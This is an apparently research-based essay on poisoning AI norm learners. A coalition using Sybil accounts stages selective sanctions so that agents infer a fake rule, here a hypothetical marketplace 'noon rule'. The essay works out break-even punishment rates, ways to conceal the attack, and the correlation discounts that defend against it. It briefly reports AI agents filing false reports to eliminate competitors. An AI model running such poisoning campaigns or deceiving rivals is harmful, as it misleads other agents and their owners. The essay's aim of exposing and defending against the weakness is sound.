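# Planting fake norms through coordinated selective sanctioning

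## What would it mean to plant a fake norm?

A norm is a rule that a group treats as binding and upholds by punishing or disapproving of those who break it. People queue, split restaurant bills and lower their voices in public places, mostly without being told to. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) separates two beliefs behind such behavior: expectations about what others typically do and about what one ought to do. If everyone in an office happens to eat soup at lunch, that is a habit, which becomes a norm once colleagues would criticize someone for eating a sandwich instead.

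Those remarks are sanctions. A sanction is an observable act of punishment or disapproval aimed at someone for what they did, and the person or account that issues it is the sanctioner. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts mockery, criticism and exclusion as punishment, along with injury and material loss. Sanctions often come without an explanation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) lists silence, avoidance and the withdrawal of cooperation as typical means, and gives the example of online communities that remove or ignore a post without explaining why.

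Norm inference is working out a group's unstated norms from its members' behaviour and sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home employee who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. The employee notices who is reprimanded and for what, and adjusts. Researchers are building software that does the same. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), simulated agents plant berries of different colours and can zap one another. If planting one colour brings zaps more often than planting another, the agents can learn from the difference. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) imagines online communities that train their own chatbots partly by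 letting them watch members sanction one another.

Such a learner treats other people's punishments as data, so an attacker can poison it by corrupting that data to make it learn what he wants. A spammer who opens hundreds of mail accounts and marks his own junk as wanted mail is poisoning the spam filter. His accounts are Sybil identities, which are many false identities controlled by a single party. A restaurant owner who writes glowing reviews of his own restaurant under forty names uses them too. AI could supply them in bulk. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), one adversary could operate thousands of AI personas that keep lasting identities and memories and vary their tone.

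A planted norm is a rule that a learner believes is established because a coalition staged the sanctions behind it. The coalition may be many parties acting together or one party using many fake (Sybil) identities. It sanctions selectively, punishing one chosen kind of act and leaving everything else alone, so that the pattern looks like a rule.

### The noon rule

In a hypothetical online marketplace, software agents buy and sell second-hand goods for their owners. Two hundred of the agents work for sellers. The posted rules forbid counterfeits and require shipping within three days, but contain nothing about the time of day. A new agent joins to sell cameras. Its owner has told it to fit in, because agents choose their trading partners and leave public ratings, and an agent with a bad reputation sells little.

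One firm secretly runs twelve of the two hundred accounts. It selects some of the listings posted before noon. A few of the twelve accounts give each selected listing a one-star rating or a curt comment, and some stop trading with the seller for a while. They ignore the rest of the morning listings and never mention the time of day. After noon, they rate fairly and trade with anyone. On days when too few honest sellers list early, one of the twelve posts an early listing and the others scold it.

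Suppose that in its first week the newcomer sees thirty listings go up before noon and ninety after. Nine of the morning listings draw some punishment, and none of the later ones do. The record of listings and times is accurate. The simplest reading is that people in this market disapprove of morning listings, so the newcomer starts waiting until noon to list its cameras, even though nobody in the market except the firm has ever thought about what time listings go up.

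### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

An attacker's most obvious aim is to exclude rivals. A competitor whose warehouse software uploads stock at dawn breaks the noon rule every day, and a newcomer that has absorbed the rule may stop trading with that competitor or add bad ratings of its own. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes a precedent for this motive, in which AI agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. An attacker may instead want to steer the newcomer. Waiting until noon does the newcomer little harm, but a coalition that can plant a listing hour can then try to plant a minimum price. An attacker may also want to discredit the newcomer. If it lectures honest sellers about a rule none of them has heard of, it looks broken, and its owner may withdraw it.

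The coalition controls its identities, the sanctions they issue and their own compliance, so it can make the twelve accounts look unalike, choose whom to punish and when, and keep most of the twelve from ever listing early. Leibo and colleagues stress that everyone who hears of a sanction learns from it what is normative, whether or not it affects its target. The newcomer can therefore learn as much from a rebuke between two of the coalition's own accounts as from a rebuke to an honest seller, and the rebuke between accounts leaves no victim to complain. The newcomer need not fear for its own ratings either. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that designers can often build machines that want to comply, and for such a machine a sanction matters only as information about what the rule is.

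The coalition cannot control the other 188 sellers, the marketplace's records or the newcomer's code. Nor can it erase the evidence against the noon rule that accumulates whenever an honest seller lists at nine and nobody objects. But honest sellers may rarely sanction anyone themselves. According to *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), learning from violations is difficult when agents mostly comply, because there are few violations to learn from. In an orderly market, the coalition's staged punishments may therefore be most of the punishment the newcomer sees.

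Where the attacker should direct its effort depends on what it knows about the learner. Li and colleagues put newcomer agents into small simulated communities, each with one hidden norm, and publicly marked every violator with a red cross. The newcomers' stated beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, kept a wrong rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty, and revised its belief only when it was sanctioned for its own move. One episode is little evidence of how often this happens, but against such a learner the coalition would do best to punish the newcomer directly, and it could worry less about honest sellers who list at nine.

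Wynn and colleagues found a different weakness in a newcomer that discussed exam questions with two established agents. The established agents answered "No response." unless the newcomer's message obeyed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". When they also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer tended to copy the quirks along with the rule, even when this used up a limited word allowance. A coalition might hardly need to punish such a learner, since uniform conduct could be enough. Yet when Li and colleagues gave every established agent an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, at least on the eight norms it had already mastered. An attacker who does not know which model the newcomer runs on would therefore need the coalition both to act uniformly and to punish deviations.

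### Why arbitrary rules are the hard case

An arbitrary rule is one whose content neither helps nor harms anyone. Such rules are also called "silly rules" in the literature. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) contrasts them with "important rules", which give someone else a direct material benefit when followed. A speed limit is an important rule because keeping to it protects other road users. A rule that people must cover their heads in public is silly in this sense because it protects nobody, even in places where a bare head causes offence and is punished. The noon rule is arbitrary as long as the time of a listing doesn't affect anyone else's trade. If morning listings sold better, a rule that kept rivals from listing then would be worth money, and a suspicious observer would have a reason to ask who gained from it.

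A learner has fewer ways to check an arbitrary norm. An agent that sees a rebuke for late shipping can confirm that late shipping leaves a buyer waiting, and a language model has probably seen many complaints about it in its training text. A morning listing has no consequence to inspect and no such history of complaints. Wynn and colleagues and Li and colleagues used arbitrary norms in their tests so that an agent could succeed only by learning from the community. In the marketplace, an agent does this by observing sanctions, many of which come from the coalition.

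Real communities care about some rules that serve no purpose, so disbelieving every such rule to guard against fake norms would mean rejecting real ones too. People care what colour a mourner wears and whether a visitor to a place of worship puts a hat on or takes it off. Leibo and colleagues recall a religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which the dissenters accepted persecution rather than conform.

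Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw on ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and carry far more arrows than they shoot. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching them, and kept only what helps an arrow fly, would break the group's norms. One man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long with bright feathers, and the others mock him. The researchers treat the uselessness of the practices as one clue that they are rules and the mockery as better evidence, but a coalition can also stage mockery.

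Such rules may even help a group by giving its members practice in punishing, as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) argues. Wynn and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Henrich and Boyd, note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. So a newcomer that finds a rule strange has learned very little about whether it is fake.

### Accusations, grudges and campaigns

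Three kinds of conduct resemble the attack closely enough to cause confusion, and each calls for a different response.

In a false accusation, everyone already knows the rule and the lie is about a fact. The coalition might report an honest seller for counterfeits, which the posted rules forbid, and a moderator could settle the matter by examining the goods. The false reports Ye and Steinhardt observed were of this type, since their agents had the norms in writing from the start. With the noon rule, however, the seller did list at ten past nine, so an investigator who checks only the facts will find all of the coalition's complaints accurate.

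A private grudge is directed at a particular person, as when a seller gives a rival bad ratings over an old quarrel, whatever hour the rival lists. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes retaliation, which rests on the injured party's own sense of wrong, from third-party punishment, in which bystanders act on a classification the group shares. Leibo and colleagues make the same distinction by scope: patterns of approval and disapproval inside a small circle reflect that circle's history, while a norm binds strangers. A careful coalition will therefore spread its punishments over many targets. A grudge can also mislead a learner without any coalition. If the hated rival lists only in the mornings, for instance, the learner may infer a norm against morning listings.

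Open campaigning applies much the same pressure without the deception. Twelve sellers could post a notice under their own names saying that they dislike morning listings and will not buy from anyone who makes them. The newcomer would then correctly learn that twelve of the two hundred sellers want a rule. If the twelve won over the rest, the market would have a new norm. On Leibo and colleagues' account, norms change through deliberate collective action of this kind.

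Their definition also shows what is being faked. For a norm to exist, they require a large group of people who do not know one another to sanction consistently and because of precedent. The firm with twelve accounts makes the group look larger than it is. Twelve real sellers could instead fake the group's independence by following a secret plan while each appears to have come to disapprove of morning listings independently. This would be deceptive even if they sincerely disliked morning listings, because the newcomer would still count one decision as twelve. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since friends who complain about something over lunch and then scold strangers for it are not fully independent either, and plenty of genuine norms must have begun that way.

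### How close published experiments come

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole attack, in which a coalition issues sanctions for show in front of a learner that infers norms from them. The threat is already known, however. Leibo and colleagues urge designers to establish whether a user can be trusted to communicate the norm before a system learns from that user, and to stress-test learning systems against coordinated adversaries.

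The experiments test separate parts of planting a fake norm. Wynn et al. and Li et al. test norm inference from sanctions, but every sanction in their communities enforces a norm that is actually in force. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello et al., 2026) tests coordinated pressure. Its language-model agents try to agree on a word, while a committed minority, a fixed share of the population, always pushes the same one. In the paper's model of a large population of DeepSeek agents, a minority of 3% could replace one particular word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. The committed agents only repeat their word and never punish other agents.

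In an experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, twelve agents paid into a common fund until they settled on a usual contribution. The researchers then replaced four of them with agents that treated half that amount as the proper contribution. After a swap at round 20, the gap between the replacements and the rest nearly closed within five rounds; after a swap at round 10, some of it remained. This offers limited reassurance about planted norms, because the replacements staged no sanctions under false identities. They were also free to adapt to the group and largely did, whereas a coalition trying to plant a norm would not give way so easily.

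## How does a machine infer a norm from punishments?

Whether twelve accounts can plant the noon rule depends on how the newcomer infers a rule from a record of punishments. Some learners count which acts come before a punishment. Others calculate how probable the punishments would be if a given rule existed. In the most recent work, the newcomer is a language model told to work out the norm for itself. Each design assumes something about who punishes and why, and a coalition could exploit that assumption.

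### Counting what comes before a punishment

*Internal agent architecture for norm identification* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2009) simulates a park where agents move about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents yell at those that litter. An agent watching them recognises the yelling as a sanction before it knows what prompted it.

The watcher keeps a history of recent events, and whenever it sees a sanction, it extracts the last few things the offender did, such as eat, litter, move. In the group's worked example, it collects ten such episodes and counts how many contain each act or sequence of acts. Littering appears in all ten, and so does eating, because agents eat before they have anything to drop. Moving appears in only four. If the threshold is set at 50%, the watcher discards moving but keeps both littering and eating as possible offences. A later paper, *Identifying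 prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), uses association rule mining for the counting, a technique that can discover from a shop's records that people who buy nappies often buy beer too.

The watcher asks another agent nearby whether one of its candidate rules is really a norm. If the agent agrees, the watcher adds the rule to its list; otherwise, it tries the next candidate.

A rule miner counts events only in episodes that end in a sanction, so it ignores littering that goes unpunished. This would help the coalition a great deal in the online marketplace. The newcomer saw thirty morning listings, nine of which drew punishment. A rule miner would ignore the other twenty-one, find a morning listing in each of the nine punished episodes and give the noon rule a perfect score. However, it would have to record the hour as part of the event. If it recorded only that a seller had listed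 something, it would suspect a ban on listing.

In these simulations, a small minority of punishers can lead the other agents to infer a norm. At the start, the park has no norm against litter, only a few agents who personally dislike it, whom the researchers call norm entrepreneurs. In one experiment in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, four agents out of 100 punished littering, and in a sample run all the agents identified a norm against it. This took 91 rounds when only the punishers could confirm the norm, and seven when any agent that had already learned it could. In the 2009 simulations, five agents out of 100 punished littering, and each reacted to a littering act only 6% of the time. When the researchers added agents that punished eating, the agents watching also inferred a norm against eating.

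The researchers present this as a way for norms to emerge, and it is one when the punishers are sincere. But the calculation would give the same result if the four agents didn't care about litter and were following a script. The firm in the marketplace controls 6% of the sellers' accounts, a larger share than the punishers had in the park.

Asking a neighbour gives only modest protection. If the newcomer asks one seller at random, it has a 6% chance of reaching a coalition account, which will confirm the noon rule. An honest seller will probably deny it. But the miner resumes its search after later sanctions, and by the twelfth question it is more likely than not to have reached at least one coalition account. The researchers recognise that the agent it asks may lie, and suggest that a learner could break the suspected rule on purpose to see what happens. That would expose a lie about a rule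 nobody enforces, but the coalition does enforce the noon rule and could punish the test.

Such a learner can also forget a norm once the punishments stop. In a simulation with four separate parks, the last punisher left one park at about round 463, and by round 560 the norms against littering and eating had both disappeared there. Some agents had moved away, and others had rechecked their norms, found no recent sanctions and dropped them. A coalition would have to keep punishing to maintain a fake norm in this kind of learner.

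### Weighing a rule against no rule at all

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner that also takes account of unpunished acts. Its world is a graph in which each point is a state an agent can be in and each link is an action that moves the agent between states. The learner starts by considering every rule it can write in a small language. A rule may require or forbid visiting a certain state. It may also apply only once an agent has reached some other state, and then govern either the next step or the rest of the agent's path.

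The noon rule would be a plain ban on the point "listed before noon". "Ship what you have sold" would be an obligation that begins when an agent reaches the point "sold". The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* can also put a time limit on an obligation, so it could represent the marketplace's requirement to ship within three days.

For each candidate rule, Cranefield's learner tracks the odds that the rule exists versus there being no norms. Every rule starts at odds of 0.5, which makes it half as likely as "no norms". After each observation, the learner multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the rule exists divided by its probability if there are no norms.

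Three numbers determine how much a punishment counts. The learner assumes that someone notices a violation with probability 0.99 and, having noticed it, punishes it with probability 0.99. It also allows for stray punishments that have nothing to do with norms, because a punisher may be malicious or may be acting on private values. A stray punishment follows any step with probability 0.01. These assumptions give the following probabilities:

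| If the candidate rule exists and the step... | Punishment follows | No punishment follows |
|---|---|---|
| breaks the rule | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| keeps to the rule | 0.010 | 0.990 |

The 0.980 is the chance of a stray punishment (0.01) plus the chance that there is no stray punishment but someone notices the violation and punishes it (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). If there are no norms, no step can break one, so the bottom row applies to every step.

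A punished morning listing is therefore about 98 times as probable under the noon rule as under "no norm". One such punishment would raise the rule's odds from 0.5 to 49. A morning listing that goes unpunished would divide the odds by about 50, so the coalition's success depends heavily on how many morning listings it leaves unpunished. A punished afternoon listing would not change the noon rule's odds, because it would be a stray punishment under both hypotheses and equally probable under each.

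The paths agents choose give the learner a second kind of evidence. The method assumes that an agent's destination and the routes to it are known, and that an agent complying with a norm picks at random among the routes the norm allows. Suppose a courier has four equally good routes, two of which cross a square, and the candidate rule forbids crossing it. If there are no norms, the courier takes each route with probability 0.25. If the rule exists and agents comply 99% of the time, the probability is almost 0.5 for each route around the square and 0.0025 for each route across it. Seeing the courier go around the square therefore roughly doubles the odds that the rule exists, while seeing the courier cross it divides those odds by 100.

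This evidence works against the coalition. Each honest seller's choice to list at nine in the morning lowers the odds the machine assigns to the noon rule, even if the coalition then punishes that seller.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a random graph of 35 points, in a scenario with seven norms, and ran each experiment 50 times. The learner observed up to 100 journeys by agents that usually obeyed the norms. They scored it on plans rather than on the exact norms it inferred. Precision was the share of its own plans that complied with the true norms, and recall was the share of compliant plans that it recognized as such. Both rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that.

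When agents broke norms 30% of the time, seeing sanctions improved the learner's precision but lowered its recall. The researchers suspect that stray punishments led it to avoid some permissible plans. If so, random malicious punishments after 1% of steps were enough to teach it some false prohibitions.

They then compared the learner with two older methods, giving each 20 observations. One was rule mining, and the other was the method from *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which ignores punishments and looks for states that agents always reach or always avoid. With violations at 1%, the Bayesian learner ended with 65% precision and 96% recall. Rule mining had 45% precision and 5% recall, and plan recognition scored zero on both.

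Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods infer norms too aggressively and forbid nearly everything an agent might legitimately do. They also say these methods infer many more norms than their own Bayesian learner, but their results show this only for plan recognition, which produced 25 to 30 rules. Rule mining averaged between 6 and 17, against about 18 for the Bayesian learner. The problem with rule mining seems to have been which rules it chose. When agents broke norms 30% of the time, its list grew from about 7 rules after one observation to 16 after twenty, while its recall fell from 5% to below 1%. A method that attributes sanctions to whatever commonly comes before them would probably behave this way. The comparison may also have favoured the Bayesian learner, since the researchers wrote the true norms in the language that learner uses.

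In all these tests, the learner obeyed its highest-ranked rules even if it considered them less likely than "no norm". The researchers call this acting conservatively, because the learner may give up some permissible actions but is less likely to break a real norm. A coalition would therefore only have to get its planted rule ranked near the top for the learner to follow it, even if the learner didn't think the rule was probable.

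The model allows for malice only as rare, independent noise. A stray punishment is equally likely after any step, and one does not make another more likely. The learner therefore has no hypothesis that describes a coalition picking out nine morning listings and punishing them all. Under "no norm", it must treat the nine punishments as separate accidents, each with a probability of 0.01, so the chance of all nine is one in a billion billion. Judging by the punishments alone, almost any rule that covers the nine listings will look like a better explanation.

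The learner also cannot tell sanctioners apart. It receives every sanction as the same symbol, so nine punishments from one account look the same as nine from nine strangers. Cranefield and colleagues propose, as future work, using trust scores to account for who is punishing.

*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) notes that most norm learners have only observed simulated societies. That study instead applied a Bayesian method to a large database of events between countries. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a model that combined probabilities with norms explained the events better than probabilities alone. This suggests that the approach can handle messy real records, but it doesn't show whether a government could plant a norm in them.

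### Language models as newcomers

A language model can write its guess at a norm in ordinary words, so it doesn't need a list of candidate rules. NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests how good those guesses are using 50 hidden, arbitrary norms. One requires everyone to leave by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and others prescribe a zigzag queue or assign seats by shirt colour.

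The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with several scripted agents. At least one of them ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see violations. At every step, the newcomer chooses a move and updates its written belief about the norm. The researchers then freeze that belief and test the newcomer in new episodes where the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without violating the norm.

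Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, managed this in 55.3% of episodes in the familiar café, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. On a sample of 25 norms, the best human performances averaged 88%.

Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error, with penalties for violations and collisions. One of them completed every task in the café without penalties. With penalties, its task score fell to 10.7%, and it spent more than half its steps waiting. So punishment can make a simple learner stop doing most of its tasks without teaching it the norm, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to sideline the newcomer.

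The language models learned mostly from sanctions on themselves. From step 40 to step 96, GPT-5.6 Sol believed a false rule that agents had to keep a certain distance from anyone in a different group, even though others made 173 moves that contradicted it. Cranefield's learner would have lowered the odds of such a rule after each of those moves.

Part of this imbalance may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The newcomer read about its own sanctions in the prompt, but saw sanctions on others only as red crosses in the current picture. Its written memory covered the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps at which it had been at fault, with no comparable record of other agents' violations. A marketplace agent with a searchable log of everyone's ratings might make better use of what happens to others.

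Training did little to correct the imbalance. Training a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm raised its accuracy from 53% to 80%. But when trained models entered the café as newcomers, they still barely changed their beliefs after seeing how others behaved or were sanctioned.

Models also came to believe in rules that nobody enforced. The researchers split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's were spurious, meaning that the true norm neither contained nor implied them. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and some areas to keep clear, even though no one had tried to mislead it. This model evidently suspects rules readily, which should make a coalition's job easier, but the coalition would still have to get it to settle on one particular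 false rule.

An irrelevant habit shared by all the scripted agents sometimes distorted what the model learned, but usually did not. In the test of such habits, the agents either all left by the same door or all paused after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms it had already mastered, but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way and missed the ban on the door.

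Every sanction in NormGym is sincere, so we can only infer how far these results carry over to staged punishment. The simulation issues the sanctions, so the newcomer has no punisher whose motives it could question. Every violation is sanctioned, and innocent moves never are. The prompt also defines a red cross as a sign that an agent has violated the social norm, so a model that follows its instructions has no reason to consider that a punishment might be staged.

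The scores therefore measure how well models use punishments they have been told to trust, not whether Claude Opus 5 would rely on a one-star rating from a stranger. The coalition's signal would also be weaker than NormGym's, since it punished only nine of the thirty morning listings. A model that fails to learn a perfectly enforced norm nearly half the time might not learn the noon rule at all. If so, models may become easier targets as they get better at learning norms, unless they also learn to take into account who is punishing and why.

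## How much selective punishment does it take to fool one learner?

The firm in the marketplace punished nine of the thirty morning listings that the newcomer saw. Whether nine is enough depends mostly on how reliably the newcomer expects a community to enforce its real rules. Cranefield and colleagues never simulated a coalition, but anyone can calculate the effect of one by putting its punishments into their published formulas.

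### The break-even share

Let *s* be the chance that someone notices and punishes a violation of a real norm, and *e* the chance of a stray punishment that has nothing to do with norms. A violation then multiplies the odds that the rule exists by one of two factors:

- punished violation: (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*) / *e*
- unpunished violation: 1 − *s*

With the published settings, *s* is about 0.98 and *e* is 0.01, which gives the factors of 98 and 0.02. Because these factors multiply, we compare their logarithms, which are 4.59 upwards and 3.92 downwards. If the coalition punishes a share *f* of the morning listings, it breaks even when 4.59 × *f* = 3.92 × (1 − *f*), or when *f* is about 46%.

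If only nine of the thirty morning listings are punished (30%), this learner's odds on the noon rule would fall from 0.5 to below one in a billion billion by the end of the week. It expects nearly perfect enforcement, so the twenty-one listings that nobody punished are overwhelming evidence against the rule. With thirteen punishments the odds would end at about one in two thousand, and with fourteen at better than two to one.

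Real communities are much less strict. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many comments in 97 popular Reddit forums broke widely shared norms, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. Moderators removed 4.86% of the violations in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020. Other users can also reply angrily or downvote a comment, so the full rate of punishment was probably higher.

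Offline enforcement is patchy too. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, sent women to drop litter near lone passengers at two railway stations in Cologne. About 15% of the passengers objected. In some trials the woman then dropped some books, so passengers could punish her more quietly by refusing to help. Without that option, 20% objected. Of the people surveyed at the same stations who said the litter would bother them but they would not punish it, 60% gave fear of retaliation as the reason. A firm using disposable accounts has much less reason to fear retaliation. Ye and Steinhardt point out that voluntary reports of misconduct among AI agents are sparse, so many violations may go unreported.

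A designer who wants the newcomer to learn real norms would therefore tell it to expect less punishment. Each row of this table gives the result for a learner with different expectations:

| Expected chance that a violation draws punishment | Expected rate of stray punishment | Factor for a punished violation | Factor for an unpunished violation | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (published settings) | 1% | 98 | 0.02 | 46% |
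| 30% | 1% | 30.7 | 0.70 | 9% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.70 | 21% |
| 20% (litter in Cologne) | 1% | 20.6 | 0.80 | 7% |
| 10.5% (Reddit, 2020) | 1% | 11.4 | 0.89 | 4% |
| 4.9% (Reddit, 2016–17) | 1% | 5.8 | 0.95 | 3% |

A learner that expects 30% enforcement and 1% stray punishment would finish the newcomer's first week with odds of nearly seven billion to one in favour of the noon rule. Four punishments would have brought the odds to about 42 to one, while three would have left them just below even.

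Tolerance helps the attacker because the learner in effect compares the share of violations punished with the share expected if the rule existed and the share expected if there were no norms. The break-even point always lies between these two benchmarks. For the strict learner they are 98% and 1%, and the firm's 30% falls below the break-even point. For the tolerant learner they are about 31% and 1%, so the firm has almost exactly matched the upper one. The tolerant learner also counts the twenty-one unpunished listings as only weak evidence against the rule, because otherwise it could not learn real norms that people enforce only now and then.

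Expecting more stray punishment only partly protects the learner. If it expects stray punishment after 10% of innocent acts, the firm's nine punishments still leave odds of 36 to one for the noon rule. It would have to expect a rate of about 19% before nine out of thirty stopped counting in the rule's favour. But it would then barely detect a genuine norm that people enforced 30% of the time, because a 30% share of punished acts would no longer be evidence for or against a rule.

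Starting out deeply sceptical does not help much either. If the tolerant learner initially gave the noon rule odds of one in a million, with stray punishment back at 1%, nine punishments would still raise those odds to about 13,500 to one in favour.

The coalition doesn't need to know which of these learners it faces, since fourteen punishments would fool every one in the table. Knowing would help more if punishments were harder to carry out. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows the victim's data and model and can delete or duplicate individual records. Deleting a handful of well-chosen records was enough to reverse a decision. The coalition can't delete an honest seller's unpunished morning listing from the newcomer's memory, but punishing that listing replaces a factor of 0.70 with one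 of 30.7, which supports the noon rule more than deletion would.

### Adding the evidence from behaviour

All of these figures are based on punishments alone. Cranefield's learner also considers what people choose to do, which makes the coalition's task much harder.

Suppose a share *c* of agents set out to comply with a norm, and the rest choose at random among all plans. If the noon rule exists, only someone who did not set out to comply would list in the morning, so seeing a morning listing multiplies the rule's odds by 1 − *c*. With the published compliance rate of 99%, that factor is 0.01. A punishment multiplies the strict learner's odds by 98, so a violation and a punishment together multiply them by 0.98, leaving the rule slightly less likely than before.

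This undermines the scene that the firm stages on slow days, when one of its accounts lists early and the others scold it. The scene has no effect on a learner that expects 99% compliance and strict enforcement. If the learner expects the same compliance but only 30% enforcement, the scene multiplies the odds by 0.31, so the firm would do better not to stage it.

The coalition can make up the loss by visibly following the rule. If half of all plans break the rule, each plan that follows it multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.5 + 0.01, or 1.99. One afternoon listing then more than offsets a staged violation for the strict learner, and two do so for the tolerant one. Offsetting an honest seller's unpunished morning listing takes thirteen afternoon listings for the strict learner and eight for the tolerant one. The firm can easily post afternoon listings because it has goods to sell anyway. If each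 of its twelve accounts posts a single item after lunch, the odds rise by a factor of about 3,900.

A learner can infer a norm from others' compliance, without seeing any punishment. The experiments in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* included no sanctions, and the agents still learned norms from one another's behavior.

A learner that expects less compliance is easier to fool. If *c* is 70%, a violation multiplies the odds by 0.3. A punished violation multiplies them by about 29 under strict enforcement and about 9 under 30% enforcement, so scolding one's own early listing again helps fool the learner.

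Suppose the newcomer expects 70% compliance, 30% enforcement and 1% stray punishment, and knows that sellers without a rule would post a quarter of their listings before noon. In its first week it sees exactly that proportion, thirty listings in the morning and ninety in the afternoon, which suggests that nobody is avoiding mornings. This divides the odds of a noon rule by about 30 million, but the pattern of punishments multiplies them by about 13.5 billion. By the end of the week, the odds are roughly 220 to one in favour of the rule. They would have favoured it with as few as eight punishments.

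If the same newcomer expected 99% compliance, the firm could punish all thirty morning listings and still fail, because too many sellers list early for the rule to be believable. The coalition would have to stage far more compliance or choose a different rule.

### Punishing one thing and nothing else

Punishing afternoon listings would not change the noon rule's odds, but it would be evidence for other rules. If the firm also punished 30% of afternoon listings, a newcomer would have three times as much evidence for a ban on afternoon listings as for the noon rule. It would rank the ban higher, and if it followed both rules it would never list anything.

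Spreading the same nine punishments at random over all 120 listings would be no better. About two would fall in the morning and seven in the afternoon. Judging by punishments alone, a learner who expects 30% enforcement would then consider both bans less likely than no norm.

An accidental pattern can cause the same difficulty. If all nine punished listings were for cameras, the newcomer might conclude that the market bans cameras. The firm should therefore punish morning listings of many goods, at many prices, by many sellers, so that the listings have only the hour in common. Declining to punish also helps, since each afternoon camera listing left alone multiplies the odds of a camera ban by 0.70.

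Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, achieved comparable precision by removing and duplicating true records. Their attack, which they call surgical poisoning, corrupts the conclusions the attacker cares about and leaves the others nearly intact. Part of the benefit for a coalition is concealment, because an owner has little reason to look for a false belief in a newcomer whose other beliefs about the market are all correct.

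### Rare acts are cheap targets

The break-even point is a share of the violations the newcomer sees, so the more violations it sees, the more punishments the coalition needs. Judging by punishments alone, a learner that expects 30% enforcement favours the noon rule once it sees four of thirty morning listings punished. If it saw three hundred morning listings, twenty-nine would have to be punished. If it saw only three all week, a single punishment would bring the odds to more than seven to one in favour of the rule.

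When an act is rare, people can also seem to be avoiding it. The method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* relies on this inference, but people may avoid something only because it is inconvenient. Cranefield and colleagues gave every plan equal weight for simplicity, and suggest that later versions could account for some plans being more burdensome than others. A newcomer that gives mornings and afternoons equal weight would expect sixty of its 120 listings before noon. If it found only thirty and assumed 70% compliance, it would multiply the noon rule's odds by about 110,000 before considering any punishments.

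A coalition facing a learner that expects 99% compliance could exploit this by forbidding something almost nobody does. Suppose the rule forbids listing between three and four in the morning. The newcomer treats all twenty-four hours as equally likely, so it expects five of the 120 listings to fall in that hour. It sees only two, and the firm punishes both. Even if the newcomer expects only 30% of violations to be punished, the odds in favor of the rule reach nearly seven to one. To plant the noon rule in the same learner, the firm would have to punish twenty-four of the thirty morning listings.

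Such a rule would be of limited use to the firm unless a competitor's software uploaded stock at that hour. The easiest rules to plant are often those that constrain few people, so an attacker has to find an act that is rare in the market but common for its victim.

### One decision counted nine times

The learner reaches odds in the billions because it multiplies by 30.7 nine times, as if nine people had independently decided to object. But the firm made one decision and carried it out nine times. If the learner knew about that decision, the second through ninth punishments would give it no new information about the other 188 sellers. The attack depends on the calculation's central error of treating colluders as independent witnesses.

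In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to earlier reports. In a simple statistical model with normally distributed errors, *m* reports whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth *m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent ones. Nine reports with perfectly correlated errors are therefore worth one independent report.

The formula is exact only in that model, but it gives a rough idea of how much correlation matters. If the tolerant learner, judging by punishments alone, counted the firm's nine punishments as one, the odds for the noon rule at the end of the week would be less than one in a hundred. If the correlation were only one third, the nine would count as about two and a half, and the odds would be close to even.

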